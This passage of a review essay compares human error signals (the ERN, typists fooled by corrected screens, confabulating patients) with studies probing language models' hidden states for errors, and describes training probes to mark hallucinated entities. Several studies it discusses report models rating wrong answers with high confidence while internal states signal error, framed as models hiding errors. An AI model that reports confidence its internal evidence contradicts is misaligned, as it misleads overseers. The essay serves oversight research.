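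The main theories of the ERN all predict this, because in each the brain needs some representation of the correct response. If the person never saw the letter clearly, the brain has little to contrast with the response they made.

Poor information also weakens the signal by changing the voltage after correct responses. This voltage is more negative when people are unsure of their answer than when they are confident, as the low bets in Shalgi and Deouell's experiment showed. The voltages after errors and after correct responses therefore become more similar, and what remains is closer to a measure of doubt, which can't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

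Shalgi and Deouell restrict their account to slips, because the missing information that causes other errors also makes them hard to detect. The trials without a letter are an exception, because people had no information about the right answer but knew a rule that let them recognise some wrong ones.

### Damage that spares awareness

Brain injuries give another way to separate the ERN from awareness. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015) compared seven men whose rostral anterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring prefrontal cortex had been damaged by burst aneurysms with seven men who had damage outside the frontal lobes and seven healthy men. Participants pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed while ignoring arrows above and below it, and then said "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong). The A′ score in the table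 measures how well their verdicts separated errors from correct responses, from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect.

| Measure | Rostral cingulate damage | Damage elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage after errors (microvolts) | −3.67 | −6.14 | −4.39 |
| Voltage after correct responses (microvolts) | −1.89 | 4.43 | 5.23 |
| Accuracy of spoken verdicts (A′) | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.990 |
| Change in accuracy after an error (percentage points) | −1.8 | +3.5 | +3.7 |

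The signal differed between errors and correct responses by about 10 microvolts in both comparison groups, but by only 1.8 microvolts in the men with cingulate damage. These men still recognised their errors as well as the others did, and their Pe was normal.

Their negative voltage after errors was about the same size as in healthy men, but a similar voltage also followed correct responses. Maier and colleagues suggest that the dorsal part of the cingulate produces this voltage by default and needs input from the rostral part to suppress it when a response is correct. A researcher who measured only the voltage after errors would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a detector that gives high scores to everything would pass a test that included only errors.

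These patients did not call many of their correct responses wrong, which they should have done if the negative voltage itself made people feel they had made an error. Their judgments must have rested on other evidence. That evidence may have been the correction that starts after a mistake, because the patients corrected their errors about as often as the comparison groups did.

Healthy men made fewer mistakes on the trial after an error, but the men with cingulate damage did not. This fits the idea that the ERN helps to adjust behaviour, but the evidence is limited. The comparison includes only six patients, because it excludes one who had corrected all his errors, and the damage could have affected accuracy in some other way. The patients still slowed down normally after errors.

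Awareness and the ERN are also not fully independent. *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage* reports that patients with thalamic damage, which can also abolish the ERN, noticed fewer of their errors in an antisaccade task. Maier and colleagues cite studies in which damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, impaired both awareness and the ERN. The two probably share some inputs, even though people can lose one without the other.

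### Typists who believed the screen

In 2010 Logan and Crump found a dissociation without recording the brain. According to Discover's *If You Correct Typists' Mistakes While They Type, Do They Notice?*, they asked 22 skilled typists to type 600 words, one at a time, and what they typed appeared below each word. On some trials the computer secretly corrected a mistake, and on others it displayed one that the typist hadn't made.

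The typists' fingers slowed after real errors, including ones the computer had corrected, but not after errors the computer had inserted. Their reports matched what was on the screen instead. According to *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, they accepted blame for inserted errors and did not report their own errors when the computer had corrected them. National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* reports that when Logan and Crump asked directly about the corrections afterwards, around 20% of the typists had noticed nothing unusual.

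Logan and Crump explain this with two control loops. An inner loop monitors the fingers and adjusts their speed, while an outer loop checks the words on the screen and supplies the answer when someone asks about mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that accurate information about an error can affect behaviour without appearing in the person's report. It also shows that a person who relies on the screen may deny a real error or report one that never happened.

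Typists also miss errors when no one is tricking them. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* analysed 14,841 typing errors from two datasets and found that typists had reported only 68% to 69% of them.

### Confabulation in patients

The errors described so far are mostly wrong movements, but some people with brain damage make errors that look more like a language model's. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes two women who acted on false beliefs without intending to deceive anyone. One, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after an aneurysm burst, was convinced that she still worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. The other, a young lawyer with an inflamed brain, searched desperately for her files because she believed she was due in court.

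Such patients act on ideas that usually come from real memories and habits, and make up stories to justify what they do. The damage almost always involves the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets, or areas directly connected to it. Schnider argues that this region normally signals when a memory that comes to mind does not belong to the present.

The test for this has two runs. In the first, people see a long series of pictures and say which ones have already appeared, which they can do from familiarity alone. The second run uses the same pictures, so all of them look familiar, and people have to say which have already appeared in the current run. Healthy people find this easy. The confabulating patients increasingly said they had already seen a picture in the current run when they had not. Other patients with severe memory loss did not show this increase. The false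 recognitions rose with the patients' confusion about time and place, and as individual patients improved on the test, they also stopped confabulating.

EEG recordings in healthy people suggest that the filter works early. In the second run, most pictures produced a negative voltage over the front of the head after 200 to 300 milliseconds, but pictures appearing for the first time in that run did not. Signs of recognition came only at 400 to 600 milliseconds, so Schnider concludes that the brain filters out irrelevant memories before it has identified their content. The filter may use the mechanism by which animals learn that a reward no longer comes. In monkeys, the same region contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward does not arrive. Healthy people made more false recognitions after taking L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

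The evidence that damage to this region is involved is stronger than the evidence for how the filter works. The evidence for the early signal comes from healthy people, and Schnider presents its failure in patients as a hypothesis. He also acknowledges that only a minority of people with the typical damage are confused about reality for long, and that almost all of them eventually recover. When researchers grouped patients by cause of illness instead of severity of memory loss, the test predicted confusion less well.

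Other researchers explain confabulation differently. Gilboa and colleagues attribute it to poor checking of what a memory contains, and found patients who failed both Schnider's test and a test of telling very similar items apart. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* favours a disturbed sense of personal time as the explanation. Others propose that patients confabulate because the invented version is more pleasant. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, from Schnider's group, reports evidence that the filter does not depend on positive emotion. Several of these accounts may be right about different patients. Schnider claims to explain only the form in which people act on false ideas and are disoriented. Many patients invent answers in conversation, and relatively few of them fail his test.

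An older explanation, that patients invent things to fill gaps in memory, is poorly supported as a general account. The temporal-consciousness paper cites studies in which researchers asked patients questions almost nobody could answer, such as what they did on 13 March 1985. Like healthy people, the patients said they didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 failed a similar test when it invented birthdays for Kalai. A model that makes up a date is filling a gap, whereas Schnider's patients mostly apply a real memory to the wrong time. A model that names a former office-holder as the current one is a closer parallel to the retired psychiatrist.

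### Stable averages and uncertain single trials

A psychologist studying anxiety wants a person's average ERN to be about the same in two sessions. A brain-computer interface that lets someone control a cursor through EEG instead has to detect the user's error signal from a single wrong movement to undo that movement.

The first kind of reliability doesn't imply the second. Averaging removes most of the scatter between trials, and a single trial keeps all of it. If people's true averages stay the same, then

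correlation between sessions = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the spread of true averages between people, σ is the scatter from trial to trial, and n is the number of errors recorded in each session. Suppose that τ is 4 microvolts, σ is 12 and n is 40. The correlation between sessions is then 0.82, which looks reassuring. Suppose also that within each person the voltage is 6 microvolts more negative after errors than after correct responses. With a scatter of 12, a detector using that voltage has an AUROC of only 0.64 on single trials. Recording 160 errors per session would raise the correlation to 0.95 and leave the AUROC at 0.64.

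Conversely, single-trial detection could be perfect even if the correlation between sessions were zero. The correlation would be zero if everyone had exactly the same ERN, because there would be no differences between people to reproduce.

Real decoders can combine many electrodes. Kirschner and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings from the whole scalp to tell which errors a person had noticed. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did best about 258 milliseconds after the response, in the time range of the Pe. This figure is only a rough guide for an interface that has to tell errors from correct responses, which is a different problem.

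An interface that performed at that level might catch 64% of wrong movements and flag 36% of correct ones. If 13% of movements were wrong, about the error rate in Kirschner's task, only one alarm in five would be right. Reversing every flagged movement would then undo far more correct movements than wrong ones.

### Expectations for a trained signal

These findings suggest that a language model's hidden states might not match its own reports about errors. Typists who judge their work from the screen can miss errors that their fingers registered, and a model that checks its answer by rereading the text might likewise miss errors registered in its hidden states. Researchers therefore have to measure both whether the internal signal is readable and whether the model admits errors honestly, because training one would not guarantee the other.

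Researchers could also adapt the typing experiment by replacing a model's wrong token with the right one, or a right token with a wrong one, before the model continues. The hidden state from which the model chose the original token would remain available to later steps. They could then see whether a probe's score follows the edited text or the model's original choice.

How well an error signal works probably depends on the type of error. A signal that compares the output with a correct alternative should work best on slips and weaken when the model has little information. The trials without a letter suggest that wrong guesses can be detected another way, because people in those trials recognised wrong responses without knowing the right one. A single AUROC over a mixture of errors could be high because the signal detects slips, even if it fails on guesses.

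The patients with cingulate damage suggest caution in interpreting experiments that delete a signal. If a model still reports its errors after researchers remove the direction that a probe reads, the probe may have been reading a real error signal anyway, because the model may have other evidence to report from.

One limit of the analogy is measurement. A scalp electrode picks up the blurred activity of huge numbers of neurons, plus noise from muscles and eye movements. Researchers can read every number in a model's hidden state and, apart from tiny rounding differences, get the same numbers whenever they run the same text through the same model. Weak single-trial detection with EEG is therefore little reason to expect weak detection with a probe. But averaging repeated recordings of the same text can't fix a poor probe, because there is almost no recording noise to remove.

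The human evidence is also limited because most of it comes from errors in button presses, eye movements and keystrokes, usually with the right answer in view or a simple rule to apply. None of these experiments shows an ERN when someone confidently states a false fact, and Schnider's filter sorts memories by whether they apply now, not by whether they are true.

The signals also differ in timing, because the ERN and the Pe follow a movement that the person can no longer take back, whereas a signal partway through an invented name could still stop a language model from finishing it. A signal that came after an agent had deleted a file would likewise be too late to prevent the deletion. The slow loss of concentration before errors, the activity of neurons that track likely conflict, and the orbitofrontal filter, all described above, can precede an action, but none of them marks a particular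 statement as false.

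## Probing studies: what error signals models have without special training

Most probing experiments use language models that were not fine-tuned to signal their own errors. The results are a baseline for deliberate training, which is worth the effort only if it gives an overseer more information about errors than an ordinary model already does.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models solve competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 by writing numbered steps followed by an answer. They then used a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems.

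The model's stated confidence was a much weaker sign of error. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated its wrong solutions 4.55 on average and its right ones 4.87, and these ratings had an AUROC of only 0.67 as an error detector. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words did about as well (0.68). The best alternative was sampling five solutions and checking whether they agreed, which scored 0.82 but required five times as much generation.

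In one example, the model had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the solution a 0.93 probability of being wrong.

Yuan and colleagues also tested how early the signal appears. At the end of the first step, a probe scored 0.79, while a classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59. They conclude that models detect their own reasoning errors internally and hide them.

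### How well the 0.95 holds up

The 3B model gave one of the best results of the nine models tested. The first score below comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, in which each fifth of the problems is used once as the test set. The second comes from 200 separate problems, and the paper reports it for only five models.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems |
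|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | – |

The median score on new problems is 0.81. The smallest model scored 0.19 lower on new problems than on the original ones, and Llama scored 0.11 higher, so a score based on 100 problems can be off by 0.1 or more in either direction. This matters most for the 32B and 72B models, whose only scores are based on 100 problems.

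The 72B model's accuracy is also odd, because it solved fewer problems than the 3B model from the same family. Yuan and colleagues capped the written reasoning at 512 tokens, and a solution cut off by that limit counts as wrong. A probe that reads the last token could score well just by telling finished solutions from unfinished ones. They don't report how many solutions were cut short, so this is only a suspicion, but truncation would explain both the low accuracy and the high AUROC.

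The first-step result comes from a smaller sample of 89 problems, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.84. On that sample the probe scored only 0.80 even with the full solution, so the paper's statement that the first step gives 98% of full performance means 98% of 0.80, not of 0.95. The text classifier was also a weak baseline, because it weighs words by how often they occur and can't check whether 52 × 5 is 260. A capable language model reading the same step would be a fairer comparison. Yuan and colleagues did not run a text classifier on complete solutions, where the probe got its best score.

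The biggest doubt is whether the probe tracks error or only problem difficulty. To check this, Yuan and colleagues had models attempt 50 problems five times each and compared the probe's scores on right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The gap, in standard deviations, was 0.55 for the 3B model, 0.63 for the 7B, 0.13 for the 14B and 0.69 for Llama. The paper's text gives the range as 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its table.

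If the scores form bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of 0.65, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.69. For the DeepSeek model the gap was −0.30, meaning wrong solutions scored slightly better than right ones, but with only 14 usable problems this could easily be chance. The 3B probe's AUROC therefore falls from 0.95 across problems to about 0.65 within a problem, so much of the 0.95 probably reflects which problems are hard.

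*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. So there seems to be a signal beyond difficulty, but a much weaker one than the 0.95 figure suggests.

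### What hidden states add to the output

An overseer who can read hidden states can usually also see the output and its probabilities, and can often sample more answers. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured what hidden states add to this information. They first trained a detector on five kinds of information: the answer, its form (such as its length), its text, the prompt, and generation signals that included token probabilities and agreement between samples. They then added the score of a probe on the hidden states as an input and measured how much the detector's AUROC rose.

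The researchers used two tasks from computer security. In one, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to recall its catalogue identifier. Identifiers that didn't exist counted as errors. The other task was a multiple-choice test.

| Model and task | Output detector | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
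| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

A better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised its gain on identifiers to 0.004. All of these improvements are statistically reliable, but an overseer would hardly notice the gains on identifiers.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues because the two papers measured different things. Yuan and colleagues compared the probe with one output signal at a time and never combined the signals into a single detector. Li and colleagues came closer to that comparison when they removed the generation signals from the multiple-choice detector for Qwen. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.57, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.26, which is similar to the 0.20 gap between Yuan's first-step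 probe and the text classifier. Hidden states hold a lot of information that the words don't show, but most of it also appears in the token probabilities and the spread of repeated answers.

The identifier task probably makes hidden states look less useful than they are. The same identifiers appeared in training and test data, so the output detector could memorise which ones were fake, which it couldn't do for an invented court ruling it had never seen. The identifier alone gave Qwen's detector an AUROC of 0.983. The multiple-choice result is a better guide, although its output detector needs several sampled answers per question and a probe needs only one. Neither task involves long reasoning, so the gain from using hidden states could be larger on mathematics.

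Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, also found that a probe had only a small advantage over a well-built baseline. They added irrelevant details to physics problems, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy, and trained the probe to predict when changing the detail would shake the model's confidence in the right answer. The probe scored 0.76, while a classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.73. With 135 sets of problems, that difference could easily be due to chance. The probe predicted sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than error, but probes for error also need to be compared with strong baselines.

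Hidden states have a clearer advantage on popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead people and models to repeat common myths. Qwen2-7B was given right and wrong answers, and a detector based on its hidden states was compared with the probability the model assigned to each answer being true. The detector scored 0.93, while the probability scored 0.48, which is no better than guessing. On three more ordinary datasets, both methods scored above 0.9.

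The detector learned from labelled myths, so it may have learned what a popular myth looks like. That would resolve the apparent conflict with the earlier argument that a firmly held false belief may leave nothing for a probe to find, because the argument allows for indirect clues of this kind, which are still useful to an overseer. It would also explain why probes trained on TruthfulQA do badly elsewhere, as the next experiments show.

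*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) suggests caution about the word "hide". It examined cases where a probe and the model's own answer disagreed in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Only one of the three datasets had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. In most disagreements, one of the two was unsure, and the probe did better largely because its probabilities matched how often it was right. A probe also gets hundreds of labelled examples that the model doesn't. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

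### From one task or language to another

A dedicated error signal has to work across tasks, and most of these probes don't. Yuan and colleagues applied probes trained on mathematics to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and got an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55. Probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself reached only 0.54 to 0.69, so there was not much signal to find.

Cho and colleagues found that between two and eight dimensions were enough to separate right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA in all 11 models they tested. Within those dimensions, they averaged the hidden states of right answers and of wrong answers, then labelled each new answer by the closer average. This worked about as well as a trained probe. But the direction between the two averages depends on the dataset. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth,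 HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the HaluEval direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction.

Training probes on several datasets at once helped a lot. For instruction-tuned models, AUROC on a dataset left out of training rose to between 0.73 and 0.91. This suggests that different tasks share part of the signal, but that training a probe on one dataset doesn't favor the shared part over clues specific to that dataset that predict error just as well.

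*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu et al., 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal and output features on seven datasets. Raw hidden states were among the best features when training and test data came from the same dataset, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were usually enough. Raw hidden states lost much of this advantage on a new dataset. Simpler summaries, such as the highest next-token probabilities or how much the internal activity varies, transferred better. Linear classifiers also generally transferred better than more powerful ones.

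Srey and colleagues then tested probes in a setting closer to real use, training them on short benchmark questions and applying them to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The probes kept some ability to spot false claims, but their performance was modest, and it was close to chance for some combinations of feature and subject. On two of the three models, methods that needed no training often did as well or better.

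Changing the language can be just as disruptive. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and trained detectors on how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, along with token probabilities. These are the AUROCs, with the training language first:

| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
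|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Alansari and colleagues are generous in concluding that the signals transfer for most models. Phi-4-mini's detectors lost almost no performance across languages, but those for the two models built mainly for Arabic fell to around chance. Aya had the best English detector, yet its Arabic-trained detector scored only 0.57 on English. The questions were the same in both languages, so a change of subject can't explain the losses. Detectors often transferred better between two Arabic datasets than between languages.

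Some probes generalize better. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained a probe on trivia questions, and it also predicted success on other datasets about factual knowledge. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) planted errors in worked solutions and left one type of error out of the probe's training. The probe still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model. In both cases the test data resembled the training data, with factual questions in the first study and planted errors in the second. None of these studies shows that a probe trained on invented names can also detect faulty arithmetic.

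### Predicting an error and detecting one

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state after the question and before the model has written anything, so there is no error yet to detect. The probe must be reading something like an estimate of how often the model gets questions of this kind wrong. Consistent with this, its score was strongly related to whether the model replied "I don't know". *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the length of the prompt. Because both probes run before the model answers, they can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same prompt.

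A probe that detects a model's errors may be using only information available in the text, not anything private to the model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) passed finished texts through a second model and trained probes on that model's hidden states. The probes could still detect unsupported statements, so detection does not require the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. In that setting, the signal is closer to a reader's judgement of the text than to a writer's awareness of a mistake. An overseer could use this method to check a closed model by running its text through an open one, though it would miss anything the closed model never wrote down.

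Stronger evidence of detection would be a signal that appears after the answer, responds to that particular answer, and affects what the model does next. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing this evidence. In the study, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and was then asked whether each answer was correct. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, so about five out of six of its rejections were correct, but it missed about two thirds of its errors.

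The researchers applied a probe to the hidden state at the line break right after the answer, before the model had seen the request to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.96 which ones the model would later reject, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of the model's stated confidence and token probabilities. The probe's target was the model's later verdict, so these figures don't measure how well the probe finds errors.

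To test whether the model uses this hidden state, they corrupted the information about the answer, which stopped the model from judging it properly. Restoring only the state at the line break brought error detection back. So at least one model assesses its answer straight after giving it, and that assessment can drive its verdict. The model can also assess answers it didn't write. Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own, which makes sense because its own errors are the ones it found most plausible.

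I would therefore describe most probe results as error prediction. Kumaran and colleagues show error detection in the stricter sense for short factual answers. Yuan's comparison within problems weakly suggests that something similar may happen in longer reasoning.

### Why reading the signal doesn't fix the error

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their signal to improve answers in four ways, and none worked well.

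The first was steering, which changes hidden states while the model writes. They took the probe's direction, scaled to length 1 (ŵ), and subtracted a multiple of the hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

At α = 1 this removes the component completely, and at α = 8 it reverses the component and makes it seven times its original size. The share of problems the 3B model solved rose from 53% to 55% at α = 1 but fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's share rose from 60% to 61% at α = 1 and to 64% at α = 8.

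Next they generated up to 12 solutions and picked the one with the lowest error score. For the 3B model, this gave 62% correct, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for choosing the most common answer. In 88% of cases, at least one solution was right. The result shows that the probe is poor at ranking solutions to the same problem, which is consistent with the small gaps in the difficulty control. It isn't evidence about causes, because this method doesn't change the model.

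The third attempt was to ask the model to revise its answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. Revising only the answers the researchers knew were wrong raised it by just 1 point. Even a perfect error detector would not have helped much here, because the model couldn't produce a better answer.

Finally, Yuan and colleagues copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing the states cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and mixing old and new states equally cut it to zero. They regard this as the strongest evidence that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But the mixture made the output incoherent, so its effect on accuracy doesn't show what the signal does in a working model. Their table also contains an exception, in which subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%.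 The accuracies in that column are all consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the gain is two problems.

Copying hidden states can work in other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied states from written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly. This recovered the answer for 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

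Steering has also had small successes. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along their correctness direction on 617 questions, which lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%. Steering the opposite way raised it to 61%. Random directions changed the error rate by less than a percentage point, so the correctness direction does affect the output. The paper also reports that deleting the direction reduces detection to chance, but this mainly shows that the probe depends on the direction, not that the model does.

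*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between detecting errors and correcting them. Qwen2.5-7B recognised only 65 of 144 medical emergencies in patient messages, while a probe on its hidden states separated emergencies from routine cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The best of four kinds of intervention corrected 19 of the 79 missed emergencies but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had recognised.

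The 0.98 score calls for caution because the probe learned to recognise emergencies, not the model's errors. In addition, 132 of the 144 emergencies came from a set written by a physician, while 188 of the 256 routine cases were real patient messages, so a classifier that only recognised which set a case came from would score 0.83.

The direction that best detects errors can even be the wrong one for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the difference between the average hidden states for real and invented entities separated the two perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. A hand-picked direction cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% without any refusals on real entities. Mishra and colleagues likewise had more success switching off four attention heads, which move information between tokens, than steering along their probe's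 direction.

A model can detect an error without being able to correct it, because a signal that a date is wrong doesn't contain the right date. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.61, though the model's outward signals did no better than chance. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found the same separation between detection and correction in behaviour alone: GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and corrected 27%, while Claude detected 10% and corrected 29%. An overseer who can look things up, or stop an agent before it acts, can use an error signal even if the model can't correct the error. The signal does need to be accurate, so the within-problem results are a bigger worry than the failed corrections.

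### Larger models

These studies probed the hidden states of models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most of the models had fewer than 15 billion. Outside researchers need open weights to do this work, which rules out the leading closed models. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, did read a frontier model's hidden states, but it gives no error-detection score.

Results from small models are hard to extrapolate to larger ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that the signal gets stronger at 32B and 72B, but they report no test on new problems at those sizes. Cho and colleagues found that detection improved with size within two model families, though only up to 14B and on answers the researchers supplied. A stronger model also makes fewer errors, which raises the share of alarms that are false, and its remaining errors may be harder ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*,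 DeepSeek was the most accurate model, at 94%, and corrected the smallest share of its mistakes, 17%.

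## Experiments that train hidden states to carry the signal

In the probing studies, the probe learned and the model stayed as it was. Researchers can also let the probe's training change the model, so that its hidden states mark errors more clearly. The most detailed experiment of this kind comes from Obeso and colleagues, whose classifier flagged the made-up residence in San Diego. The method has five steps:

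1. Have the model write answers, then label each name, date or other detail in them as right or wrong.
2. Attach a linear probe to the hidden states of one layer and add LoRA matrices to the layers before it.
3. Run the labelled text through the model and compare the probe's scores with the labels.
4. Adjust the probe and the LoRA matrices together to bring the scores closer to the labels.
5. Throughout, apply a KL penalty to keep the model's next-token probabilities close to the original's.

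The fourth step is where the auxiliary probe loss does its work. The usual loss for a probe is −ln p for a false token and −ln(1 − p) for a true one, and its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

(p − y)·w

where p is the probe's score, w its direction, and y is 1 for a false token and 0 for a true one. Training moves against the gradient. If the probe gives an invented name a score of 0.3, then p − y is −0.7, and training pushes the hidden state along w with a strength of 0.7. If it gives a genuine name the same score, training pushes that hidden state the other way with a strength of 0.3. Tokens that already have the right score barely move.

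Training adjusts weights that all tokens share, so it can't change each hidden state separately. It can raise the scores of false tokens without raising those of true ones only if the earlier layers already differ between the two. That difference might be knowledge of the fact or signs of a guess, but it might also be only the subject of the text.

### What a better score could mean

Training may only make existing information easier to read. A linear probe misses information that does not lie along a single direction, and the LoRA matrices can rearrange that information so that it does. This could be tested by putting a more powerful probe on the original model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small multi-layer network instead of a linear probe and leaves the model unchanged. If such a probe matched the LoRA probe, the information must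 have been in the original model. But a multi-layer probe can also do some of the computing itself, which is why *Grounding Probes* uses only linear ones. A match would therefore show that the model had the information needed to make a judgement, but not necessarily that it had made one.

The model may instead learn to compute a new check. After writing a date, for example, it could retrieve what it knows about the event again and compare that with the date it wrote. An overseer would probably be happy with either result, but a new check would mean that the original model was not monitoring itself in this way.

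The third possibility is that the model learns quirks of the dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors based on hidden states performed much worse on new datasets, even when the model stayed fixed. Training the model as well creates many more ways to fit such quirks.

### Labels from web search

Obeso and colleagues needed long answers with every invented detail marked. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and wrote about ten times as many new prompts on specialist topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. Five open models answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, looked them up on the web and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities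 with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as hallucinations. If a fifth of the entities in ordinary answers were false and the labelling made mistakes at these rates, only 56% of its "hallucination" labels would be correct.

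Training on thousands of examples can average out random labelling mistakes, but some mistakes may be systematic. Claude was instructed to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose "insufficient information" if it couldn't confirm them. A true but obscure detail could therefore be labelled a hallucination. A probe would then learn to flag obscurity, and would score well on the test for doing so, because the test labels came from the same procedure.

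### The span-max loss

Labels apply to whole phrases, or spans, but the probe scores single tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

L_probe = (1 − ω)·Σ c·loss(each token) + ω·Σ loss(highest-scoring token in each span)

The first sum covers all tokens, and c is 10 inside a labelled span and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entities. The second sum is the span-max loss.

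Suppose the phrase splits into four tokens, with scores of 0.05 for "born", 0.05 for "in", 0.10 for "20" and 0.90 for "02". Without the weights, the four token losses add up to 8.4, nearly all of it from tokens that contain no mistake. The span-max loss is only 0.1, because one token in the false span already has a high score. If the phrase were true, the span-max loss would be 2.3, and only lowering the highest score would reduce it. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first gets feedback on every token and then learns to concentrate on the tokens that reveal the mistake.

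### The gain from changing the model

The probe was 95% of the way up the model, at layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Obeso and colleagues compared it with three output signals: the probability of the chosen token, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and semantic entropy. The table gives AUROCs for the probe and for the best of the three signals in each case.

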